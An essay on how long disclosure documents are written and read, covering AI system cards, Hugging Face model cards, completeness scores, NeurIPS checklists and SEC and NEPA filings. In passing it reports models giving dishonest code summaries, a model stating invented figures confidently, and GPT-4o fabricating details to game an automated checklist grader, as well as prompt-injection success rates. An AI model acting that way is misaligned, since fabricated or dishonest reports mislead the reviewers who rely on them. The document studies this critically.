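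A developer that wrote such a list might choose to leave off the last two rows, where the later card has less detail. But anyone else can compile one as long as successive cards cover subjects in the same order, as Anthropic's largely do.

### Who reads a card this long, and how

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at Don't Worry About the Vase and has reviewed many of these cards, already reads them for what has changed. His review *Claude Opus 4.8* concentrates on what was new in "another 244 page system card". He then skipped parts of the Fable 5 card, and his review of the Fable 5.1 card focuses on areas of change. If such a committed reader skips pages, probably very few people outside Anthropic read all of them. Skipping works best for readers who know the earlier cards, because a newcomer cannot tell which pages are old and may spend an hour on standard wording.

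Defenders reply that nobody needs to read the whole card, because specialists read only their own part. Some evidence supports this. On the day of release, Digital Applied (2026), an agency writing for engineering teams, picked out a handful of results. One, on page 95, is that attackers who planted instructions in coding material succeeded in 0.41 per cent of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. Another, on page 155, is that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Page numbers and a detailed contents list let a team find such figures quickly, so the other 300 pages barely slow it down.

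This works less well for findings that concern everyone. The overall misalignment rating is in the chapter on catastrophic risks, which an engineer choosing a coding assistant has no particular reason to open. Such readers need a good short summary, and Anthropic's summaries vary in quality. Its Transparency Hub has a summary table for each model, but the capabilities entry for Opus 4.7 just refers readers to Section 8 of the full card.

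The newest defence of long system cards is that an AI model can now read them for you. On Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi tells confused readers to ask one. Anthropic also uses a model this way, and about two pages of the Fable 5 card are given to Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Asking a model probably works well when readers know which fact they want, such as the success rate of a particular attack, because they can ask for the page number and check the answer in a minute.

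It is less reliable for an open question such as "Is there anything here I should worry about?", because a reader can check what the model includes in its answer but has to go through the card to find what it left out. The evidence in Anthropic's cards is mixed. Dishonest code summaries fell sharply, but Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often failed to verify important claims, and testers in the chemical-weapons exercises found that Mythos 5 gave figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. None of these results comes from summarising a 300-page report, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would do it.

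Human summaries can also be wrong. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a news brief on the August Risk Report, correctly reports the change from "very low" to "low". But it places the change under "Threat Model 2", which in Anthropic's autonomy numbering is the automation of research. The change belongs under threat model 1, misalignment. A reader who looked up the second threat model in the report would find the wrong chapter.

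Even an accurate AI summary of one card cannot reveal a change that the card doesn't mention. A model could catch the new rating from the Opus 5.5 summary only if it also had the corrected version of an earlier card and a user asked it to compare the two. Fable 5 is also an awkward choice for this job because its classifiers trigger on topics related to biology and hacking, so a question about those chapters may go to Opus 4.8 instead.

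## Templates, checklists and completeness scores for model cards

Most model cards are far shorter than Anthropic's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected 1,247,149 cards from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. The median card has about 238 words and takes a minute to read. The mean is about 436 words because a few cards are very long, the longest at roughly 2.8 million words.

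Hugging Face gives developers a model card template with standard sections, such as training, evaluation and limitations. The cards don't go through anything like peer review, so they show what developers write when they have a template and little outside pressure.

### Which sections developers fill in

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied the model cards on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43 per cent) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

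| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had made a model than how well it worked or where it failed, which is what a buyer mainly needs to know. Training sections were also becoming more common, while limitations and evaluation sections were becoming rarer.

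Some of the limitations sections contain very little information. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89 per cent of these sections included a disclaimer, such as the boilerplate statement that the model is "not intended for production". Only about half described a limitation of the training data, and about half a limitation of the model itself. One developer gave a more useful warning, that a summarising model may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a user with long documents would know to choose another model.

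The template hasn't produced uniform headings either. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. These cards mostly lack the advantage of structured fields.

Cards have since become more common. About 67 per cent of the models in Laufer and colleagues' collection had one. The average card was also longer than in 2022, when Liang and colleagues found a mean of 191 words, although the two teams may have counted words differently. But when developers adapt an existing model, their cards tend to be shorter than the original's and to contain more template and automatically generated text. The typical problem on Hugging Face is therefore too little information.

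### Whether better cards attract users

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The top tenth, whether ranked by downloads or by likes, had longer cards than the bottom 80 per cent, with more code examples and more links to research papers and to GitHub. This does not show that developers should simply write more. The study measured length in words, which does not distinguish useful text from filler. Popular models may also come from organisations that can afford to pay someone to write a good card.

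Liang and colleagues tested the effect of cards more directly. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

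In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, while the control group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, about the same as the 2.4 per cent in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That seems unconvincing to me as an explanation of the difference, because the uploads were only a week apart and the three weeks after each one included the holiday.

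Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card is informative. A card that clearly describes a model's weaknesses may persuade some people to choose a different model, and downloads would then fall because the card had informed them. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a reporting template, recommends measuring readers' comprehension as well as the effort of writing, and acknowledges that its own format has not yet been proven useful.

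### How a completeness score works

The AI Transparency Atlas, from December 2025, scores documentation automatically. It works in five steps:

1. Mamirov and colleagues listed 36 items that they expect developers to document and gave each a weight, for a total of 100 points. They based the list partly on the European Union's documentation rules. An account of the model's hallucinations (false statements that it presents as fact) is worth 4 points, and its release date is worth half a point.
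2. For each item, software searches the web for relevant passages in model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code pages.
3. Three language models read the passages separately. Each labels the item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
4. The label with a majority of votes wins.
5. The software converts the labels to points and adds them up.

Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars. This makes it practical to score every new release, which would be expensive with human graders.

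A completeness score depends heavily on the checklist. The Atlas gives xAI about 80 per cent, while the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives it 14 out of 100. Both scores could be fair, since 45 of the Atlas's 100 points are for safety evaluations and critical risks, while the index covers many other subjects. Some of the Atlas's weights are debatable. The results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are worth 1 point, while the model's token count is worth 2.

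A more basic problem is how much credit to give for vague text. Suppose two developers fill in the item on hallucinations:

- **Developer A:** "We take accuracy seriously and have tested the model extensively for hallucinations."
- **Developer B:** "On 1,200 questions about Indonesian tax law, the model gave a false answer to 19 per cent."

Both entries are invented, and so are the last two scoring rules in the table, although the second uses the Atlas's labels.

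| Scoring rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for any text | 4 | 4 |
| Full credit for "detailed", half for "mentioned" | 2 | 4 |
| Credit only for a result and the number of questions | 0 | 4 |

The first rule is in real use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, a test of software that writes cards, define completeness by comparing a card with a reference card:

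completeness = fields filled in both cards ÷ fields filled in the reference card

If the reference card has ten filled fields, a card that fills all ten with uninformative sentences gets a completeness score of 1, while a card with eight measured results and two honest blanks gets 0.8. Anyone who looked only at completeness would prefer the worse card, though Zhang and colleagues also use other measures of quality.

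The Atlas's three labels are an improvement, but partial credit could still let a vague document outscore one that covers safety in detail. Mamirov and colleagues don't say how much credit the label "mentioned" earns. If it earned half, a developer could write one vague sentence for each of the 36 items and score 50. Another developer could document every item on safety evaluations and critical risks in detail, leave out everything else, and score 45.

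Mamirov and colleagues recognise that developers may write to raise their scores. They reply that superficial statements score lower than detailed ones, and that comparing a company with its peers would expose selective disclosure. This should discourage sentences like Developer A's, but a developer could still invent one like Developer B's, because the graders read about the tests without repeating them.

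Scorers can address vague text by requiring particular facts, as in the last row of the table, and by making gaps visible. Evaluation Cards, a public site that puts developers' test results into a standard record, also displays what each developer did not disclose. Readers can then learn from a blank, and the developer has less reason to cover it with a sentence like Developer A's.

### Checklists in peer review

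AI researchers have used checklists for years when they submit papers, so there is some evidence on how authors respond to them. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires authors to attach one to every paper. The 2024 version had 15 questions, and authors answered each with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a justification. One question was whether the paper reported error bars, which show how uncertain a result is.

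Authors can answer "no" to a checklist question, and a reviewer can learn of an important gap from that one word. In 2024, a notable number answered "no" on error bars and on sharing their code and data.

Checklists can improve reporting. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the 2019 NeurIPS checklist, cites evidence that a checklist for medical trials made reports more complete on 22 items. The results at NeurIPS were less clear. Only 34 per cent of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating a paper. About 40 per cent of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5 per cent of those papers, though they may have missed code in some of the rest.

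*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". An author who has fabricated a result can tick the boxes as easily as an honest one.

In 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tested whether a language model could help authors with their checklists (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). Volunteers made 234 submissions of papers and checklists. GPT-4 compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements, which only the authors saw. About 70 per cent of those who completed the surveys found the feedback useful, although inaccuracy was the most common complaint.

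In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper again. More than half of the justifications they revised had at least doubled in length, but GPT-4's ratings improved only slightly. It rated 13 per cent of the revised justifications higher than before and 5 per cent lower, compared with 7 per cent higher and 12 per cent lower for the justifications left unchanged.

Much of the new text probably went into the checklist instead of the paper. Fourteen authors said they would expand their justifications, and six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing. Five others had received useful suggestions but had no room for them under the page limit. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) reproduces the current instructions, which exclude the checklist from that limit but call for justifications of only one or two sentences.

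Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and gave it three attempts with feedback from the assistant. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o sometimes invented a description of the hardware or a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks even though it had the paper to check them against. The test shows that an automatic grader can reward specific details that are false. It doesn't show that real authors cheated, because the researchers wrote the test submissions themselves using GPT-4o.

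### Software that writes cards

Laufer and colleagues' collection includes roughly 610,000 models without a card. Writing those cards by hand, at 40 minutes each, would take about 400,000 hours, so developers would understandably want software to do it.

Automatic text can be useful when the software has measured something. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came from two model-building tools. Such tools can track the carbon emissions of training and add the figure to the card, so the developer doesn't have to work it out.

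Language models can draft a whole card, but this is riskier. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 2,541 research papers and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so software that fills in more fields is more likely to add something the paper does not support. Leaving a field blank is often correct, but a score like the Atlas's gives no credit for it.

These tools make it much easier to add text. A developer can have one model write a card and another grade it, then repeat until the score rises, much as GPT-4o did with the NeurIPS checklists. Grading for the Atlas cost less than six cents per model. A 600-word card still takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, whether it took 40 minutes or a few seconds to write.

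### A template that asks for evidence

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and McCaslin and colleagues designed it to resist superficial compliance. For instance, they preferred to ask whether a report states what experience the people who wrote the test questions have in the field, rather than whether it describes how the developer made the test.

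| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The kind of attacker the test concerns; a sample question and answer |
| Test design and grading | 9 | The number of questions; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | 3 | The exact version tested; which safeguards were active |
| Performance | 3 | The average or highest score; the margin of uncertainty |
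| Comparison | 5 | Human experts' qualifications and scores, or the reason for having none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; which results would have changed it |

For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it meets all the minimum requirements, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the further ones. On uncertainty, for example, "The model scored 61 per cent" gets no points. Adding "95 per cent confidence interval: 57 to 65" gets half a point, and also stating that the developer ran the test five times gets the full point.

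A developer gets credit only for facts stated in the report itself, so the cross-references in OpenAI's shorter updates would not count. This rule will make cards longer and increase the text repeated from one to the next, but it saves readers from searching other documents for facts. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement instead.

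In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three documents from spring 2025: OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted how many of the applicable criteria the reporting on each test met at least partly. In the o3 card, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude 4 card met more than 11 of 23, even though the card is over a hundred pages long, and no test in the Gemini card met more than 5 of 19.

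The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, in a version where the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of the card would have seen no progress on an ability that was improving. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's later recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide differences.

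Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three documents, so each developer could improve by copying the others. None of the documents met any of the other seven. For example, none included a sample question, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended one in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025).

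Following STREAM would add some length to a model card. A typical test requires answers to 18 criteria, and another five can apply once to the whole report, so a card with ten tests needs 10 × 18 + 5 = 185 answers. At 40 words each, the answers would total 7,400 words, which is about half an hour of reading and less than a tenth of the length of the Fable 5 card. A developer could shorten them by putting many in a table.

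STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed test. The first version also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not cover studies of how much a model helps people, such as the crop-protection exercise that gave Anthropic its strongest evidence about Mythos 5.

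## Risk sections in American company reports

Companies listed on American stock markets also fill in a template, but a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reads the result, and shareholders can sue over it. Each year the companies file a report called Form 10-K with the SEC. It has numbered items for subjects such as the business, legal proceedings, management's discussion of the results and the accounts. Since December 2005 most companies have also had to complete Item 1A, "Risk Factors", which covers the most significant things that make the company speculative or risky.

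The SEC asked companies for everyday language without boilerplate, and it sometimes objects when they don't comply. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes a complaint to Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials. The company had warned that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets, and an SEC official called the warning "too broad and generic".

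### A law that rewards warnings

Many companies published risk warnings before 2005 because of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Congress was concerned that the threat of shareholder lawsuits discouraged managers from publishing forecasts, so it created a "safe harbour". A company is not liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if the forecast comes with "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make actual results differ materially.

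Suppose a toy company forecasts higher sales, and sales fall because a port closes. Shareholders who sue have a weaker case if the company had warned of shipping delays. The company can't know what will go wrong, so it has a reason to warn about strikes, tariffs and warehouse fires too. Each warning adds only a few sentences and might help it avoid a lawsuit. The company can also put its warnings in the 10-K and refer to them in press releases and calls with investors, so the 10-K also collects warnings for forecasts made elsewhere.

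The word "meaningful" limits this protection. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, report that courts have refused to protect "cursory" warnings and ones too cryptic for an average investor. In a 2004 case against Baxter International, a medical products company, the court objected that the warnings had "remained fixed even as the risks changed". A company that wants protection should therefore keep its warnings current and specific, but it gains little by deleting old ones. Nelson and Pritchard expected companies to keep a warning until it became obviously irrelevant, like one about the "Year 2000" computer problem in 2001.

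Risk warnings may benefit even investors who never read them, by making companies more willing to publish forecasts. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared companies that had published risk factors voluntarily with those that began only after the 2005 mandate. The second group then issued more forward-looking statements, apparently because managers thought the risk of lawsuits had fallen (summarised in HKUST, 2022).

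### How the reports grew

Dyer and colleagues studied 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed for 1996 to 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. At 240 words a minute, the time needed to read a report of median length rose from about an hour and a half to almost three and a half hours.

| Measure | Median report over the whole period | Trend from 1996 to 2013 |
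|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 6% of words | From about 800 words to almost 3,300 |
| Boilerplate | 29% of words | Number of words roughly tripled |
| Stickiness | 67% of words | Number of words roughly tripled |
| Specificity | 51 particulars per 1,000 words | Down by about 0.7 a year |
| Hard information | 18 informative numbers per 1,000 words | Down by about 0.3 a year |
| Fog index | 21 years of schooling | Up by about 0.02 a year |

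The last three trends allow for differences in companies' size, industry, debt, profitability and several other features. Hard information excludes numbers such as dates and section headings. The Fog index estimates how many years of education a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables)

A text with 25-word sentences in which 28 per cent of the words are long scores 0.4 × (25 + 28) = 21.2, about the same as the median 10-K. The reports were hard to read throughout the period and became only slightly harder, since the trend in the table adds up to less than half a year of schooling.

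Specificity fell more, by about 12 or 13 particulars per 1,000 words over 17 years, compared with an average of 52 per 1,000. But the typical report more than doubled in length, so it probably contained more particulars in total at the end than at the beginning, as the Japanese risk sections did.

### New rules or fear of lawsuits

Dyer and colleagues studied what the extra words were about, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. "Actuarial", for instance, is much more common in text about pensions than in text about financial derivatives. The software sorted the text of the reports into 150 topics, and the researchers measured how much each one grew. They concluded that three topics, each tied to a new rule, accounted for nearly all the growth in length.

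| Topic | Rule behind it | Growth in median length | Boilerplate | Stickiness | Particulars per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value (estimates of what assets are worth now) | An accounting standard that took effect in 2007–2008 | 4,300 words | 36% | 84% | 19 |
| Internal controls (checks that keep the accounts accurate) | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, from 2004 | 2,200 words | 87% | 90% | 26 |
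| Risk factors | Item 1A, from 2005 | 2,100 words | 29% | 86% | 14 |
| All text not written to comply with a specific rule | None | Little change in most categories | 23% | 65% | 54 |

The timing supports this explanation. Text on fair value was almost absent before 2007 and then rose steeply, and text on risk factors and internal controls jumped when the rules on those topics took effect. Dyer and colleagues also examined 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the American rules on the latter two topics. Those reports contained almost nothing on either topic, before or after the rules changed.

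Text about internal controls peaked at about 3,900 words in 2006, then dropped to about 2,100 after a new standard let auditors combine two separate reports into one. The regulators removed a requirement that had made companies print similar material twice, rather than setting a page limit.

The researchers also tested whether fear of lawsuits could explain the growth instead. The upward trends remained after they controlled for each company's litigation risk, along with mergers, research spending and other factors. Differences in litigation risk therefore explain little of the growth over time.

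Lawyers may still be partly responsible for the length. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers about an earlier version of the study, mentions the complaint that corporate lawyers tell companies to disclose every related detail, whether or not it matters. Even when a rule requires a company to cover a subject, fear of lawsuits may determine how much the company writes about it. A measure of which companies are most likely to be sued would not detect caution that all their lawyers share.

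"Virtually all" also seems too strong. The three topics together grew by about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. One reason for the gap is that the median lengths of separate topics need not sum to the median length of a report. If three companies each add 3,000 words on a different subject, every report is 3,000 words longer, but the median length of each new subject is still zero. Even among the 15 topics that grew most, the three account for only about three-quarters of the increase in median words. It is safer to conclude that no other subject common to most companies grew nearly as much.

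Dyer and colleagues also checked whether the new topics had replaced similar discussion under other headings, and found no reductions large enough to offset the additions.

Companies often responded with less useful text to rules that mattered less to them. When Item 1A took effect, the fifth of companies with the steadiest share prices still added a lot of risk text. Their additions had more boilerplate and repetition, and fewer numbers, than those of the fifth with the most volatile prices. In response to the internal controls rule, the companies most and least likely to have problems added almost the same amount of text. Under the fair value rule, by contrast, companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, added more than twice as much as companies with few, so companies with little to report seem to have had more freedom to write little here.

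Dyer and colleagues caution that their results describe the trends but cannot show whether the changes were good or bad. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, adds that this high-level approach gives a good overview but is a weak basis for strong conclusions about any single finding. Miller's caution applies particularly to the claim about the three topics.

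### Warnings from companies that expect lawsuits

Litigation risk better explains which companies write the most. Nelson and Pritchard selected 181 companies with a high risk of shareholder lawsuits and 112 with a low risk, and followed their warnings from 1996 to 2010. They searched the early reports by hand because companies had no fixed place for the warnings.

In the high-risk group, the median risk text grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. Much of that growth came before companies were required to disclose risks. In the low-risk group, the median never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary. It rose sharply in 2005 but usually stayed below half the high-risk group's median.

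Before the mandate, companies at higher risk of being sued also wrote warnings that were easier to read, and they revised them more from year to year. To measure revision, Nelson and Pritchard split each text into overlapping three-word phrases and divided the number of phrases found in both years by the number found in either. A score of 1 means the texts are identical. The median was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. Warnings from two different companies typically score about 0.01, so even the high-risk companies reused much of their text.

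These results only partly support the complaint about litigation-proofing. The threat of a lawsuit made companies write more, but it also gave them a reason to keep the text current, since a court might reject stale warnings. It gave them no reason to cut text, and Nelson and Pritchard found that a company's risk section grew when its litigation risk rose but did not shrink significantly when that risk fell.

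They also tested whether the amount of risk text predicted share price volatility the following year. In the voluntary period, high-risk companies that wrote more went on to have more volatile share prices, even after allowing for their earlier volatility, but low-risk companies that wrote more did not. After the mandate, more text was followed by more volatility in both groups, and the difference between them was no longer significant. So the rule probably got some useful information out of companies that had previously disclosed little.

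This finding is more favourable to the mandate than the one about boilerplate, but both can be true. Nelson and Pritchard grouped companies by their risk of being sued, while Dyer and colleagues grouped them by the volatility of their shares. A company can also improve a few vague sentences and still write a more generic section than a riskier company does. The improvement in revision was brief, as low-risk companies rewrote their warnings heavily in 2005 but soon went back to changing them as little each year as before.

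### Changes that investors miss

A report that mostly repeats last year's text can still be informative, because the few changes may matter a great deal. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) tested this on annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. They compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. Each month they sorted companies into five equal groups by how much their text had changed.

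Cohen and colleagues then calculated the return from buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and selling short those whose reports had changed most. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes a profit if the price falls.) With larger companies given more weight, this strategy earned 0.34 to 0.58 per cent a month more than standard risk factors would predict, or up to about 7 per cent a year. When they compared only the risk sections, one version of the test gave 1.88 per cent a month, but results for individual sections varied between versions, and the researchers describe these results as suggestive.

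Baxter, the company from the 2004 court case, is their main example. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned that it might have to bear additional charges related to Colleague, its infusion pump. In the next year's report, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned recalls 50 per cent more often. Baxter filed that report on 23 February 2010, and its share price barely reacted. In late April *The New York Times* reported that regulators were getting tougher on infusion pumps, and in early May it reported a recall of the Colleague. Baxter's shares fell by more than 20 per cent in the two weeks around these articles.

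One of the four similarity measures divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The old Baxter sentence had 15 distinct words. The new one kept them all and added five, so the similarity is 15/20 = 0.75. The stickiness measure would not detect this change, because the last nine words of the sentence are the same in both years and the eight-word rule counts the whole sentence as carried over. The sentences behind a high stickiness score can therefore include some that a careful investor would most want to see.

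About 86 per cent of the changes in the sample were negative in tone. Cohen and colleagues suggest this may be partly because most shareholder lawsuits concern bad news that a company left out. When changes were positive, share prices tended to rise later.

Earlier researchers found that share prices hardly moved when companies filed heavily changed reports, and took this as a sign that the reports had become less informative. Cohen and colleagues also found no reaction at filing, but they concluded that investors had overlooked information in the reports, because the changes predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Part of the evidence comes from the SEC's download records. The delayed effect on the share price was weaker when more of a report's readers had also downloaded the previous year's edition.

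About a third of the reports made explicit comparisons, such as "compared to last year", and the delayed price movements came mainly from the other two-thirds. This is good evidence that a list of changes would also help readers of successive system cards. Companies already print last year's figures beside this year's in their accounts, but readers have to compare the text themselves.

The figures cover a period that ended in 2014. Software can now easily compare two documents, so competition among professional investors may have reduced the profit since then. A private investor who reads only the latest report would still miss the changes.

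### Whether specific warnings help

The growth in length would matter less if the added text were specific. Hope and colleagues scored the specificity of risk sections in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, using the same measure as Dyer and colleagues. Accounting students also rated 95 sections by hand, and their ratings correlated moderately with the software's scores (0.51).

The researchers then measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around filing, after allowing for market movements. Prices moved slightly more when the risk section was more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity, a typical difference between companies, added 0.08 percentage points to an average movement of about 4 per cent. Mentions of money and dates contributed most, while names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant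 effect on their own.

Hope and colleagues tested whether a specific risk section might simply be a sign of a company whose shares move a lot anyway. They compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its share price movements from 2001 to 2004, before Item 1A existed. They found no relationship, which makes that explanation less likely.

Specific warnings also seem to help professional readers. Since 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley has made its analysts publish a best case and a worst case for each share, as well as a main forecast. A good analyst should give a wider range when the main forecast is more likely to be wrong. In a sample of 627 forecasts, analysts did this for companies whose risk sections were in the most specific fifth. For companies in the least specific fifth, the width of the range had little relation to the size of the error.

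Stronger reactions do not always lead to better decisions. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports controlled experiments in which specific wording about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A company could exploit this by describing a serious risk in reassuring detail.

Hope and colleagues identify competition as a cause of vagueness, one that the usual complaints leave out. Companies that spent more on research and development, and so had more secrets to protect, wrote less specific risk sections. A page limit would not change that incentive. Lawsuits may sometimes push companies to be more specific. In 2015 shareholders sued the online furniture retailer Wayfair, alleging that its risk section discussed competition without naming Overstock, a competitor.

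In this sample too, the number of specific details in risk sections rose between 2006 and 2011, but more slowly than the number of words. Dyer and colleagues write on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that, of the three growing topics, only risk factors appeared to give the market new information. By their measures, risk factors were also the least specific of the three, which is a good reason not to treat a low specificity score as proof that a text is useless.

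### The two-page summary

In 2020 the SEC began requiring companies with risk sections longer than 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages for readers with little time. It also let companies replace the full history of their business with an update, and link to legal information that appeared elsewhere in the report instead of repeating it. The SEC wanted to make the reports more readable and discourage repetition.

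Swift and Colon (2024), in *A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K*, compared reports from 75 of the largest American companies in the two years before the change and the two years after. Risk and business sections became longer. The risk sections also became more negative in tone, with no significant improvement in readability. Legal proceedings sections did not become significantly shorter or less repetitive, although half of them shared at least 91 per cent of their wording, on average, with the same company's sections from the other three years. Companies mostly seem to have kept text that the change allowed them to cut.

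Swift and Colon also read the documents and found, without saying how many, that many companies had trimmed their risk sections to slightly under 15 pages, which meant they did not have to write a summary. These companies shortened their text, but their readers may have been worse off than readers of a 16-page section, who would at least get the main points on two pages. A rule that required a summary at any length would have removed the incentive to stay under 15 pages.

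The study cannot show that the rule made risk sections longer. It has no comparison group of exempt companies, and it covers 2018 to 2022, a period that includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave almost every company new risks to describe. The rule also didn't require companies to shorten the full section, so growth in that section does not mean that the summaries failed. To judge the summaries, researchers would have to test whether investors who read them find the important risks faster, or notice more of them, than investors who have only the full text. Swift and Colon measured the wording of the reports and did not test readers.

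## Environmental impact statements and their page limits

American government agencies also write long documents under threat of lawsuits, including environmental impact statements, which have had a recommended page limit since 1978. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement that describes the effects and compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing.

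The agency publishes a draft and invites public comments. It then publishes a final statement that responds to them, followed by its decision. NEPA doesn't require any particular decision. Under NEPA alone, an agency can approve a road that will destroy a wetland if it has studied the damage first.

### How an omission can stop a project

Opponents of a project can challenge the statement in court. The judge asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the likely effects, and can send the decision back for more study and stop the project in the meantime.

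NEPA doesn't mention judicial review, so judges worked out the rules themselves. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that judges should examine closely whether agencies had followed the law's procedures, but leave the final choice to the agencies. That year another court halted work on the Gillham Dam because the government had not assessed the alternatives well enough. The court also ruled that an impact statement should include criticism from the project's opponents.

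*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that courts usually accept an agency's conclusions on subjects it has studied but are much less forgiving about subjects it left out. Suppose an agency plans a bridge near a colony of bats. A judge will probably accept five pages concluding that the noise will do the bats little harm, even if some biologists disagree, but the agency's opponents have a much stronger case if it doesn't mention the bats.

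Covering a subject in an impact statement doesn't always satisfy a court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a critic of these rulings, complains that courts have also faulted agencies for using old or insufficiently detailed data, or for failing to examine one more alternative.

### How the statements grew

Bennon and Wilson cite a count of 423 impact statements drafted by state highway departments in the summer of 1971. The best count for recent years is *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

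| Statements | Number | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Highway drafts, summer 1971 | 423 | Most under 15 pages; six over 85 |
| Final statements, all agencies, 2013–2018 | 656 | Mean 661 pages, median 447 |
| Appendices to those final statements | | Mean 1,042 pages, median 423 |
| Final statements, Federal Highway Administration, 2013–2018 | 52 | Mean 742 pages, median 437 |

A few very long documents raise the averages. Four statements for a national emergency services communications network averaged 5,654 pages, and without them the overall mean would be about 630 pages.

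The two highway rows give the fairest comparison, and they still show a large increase in length. But recent statements probably cover larger and more contentious projects, because agencies increasingly kept smaller projects below the threshold for a full statement. Agencies completed 1,776 impact statements of all kinds in 1976 and only 120 to 167 a year between 2010 and 2018.

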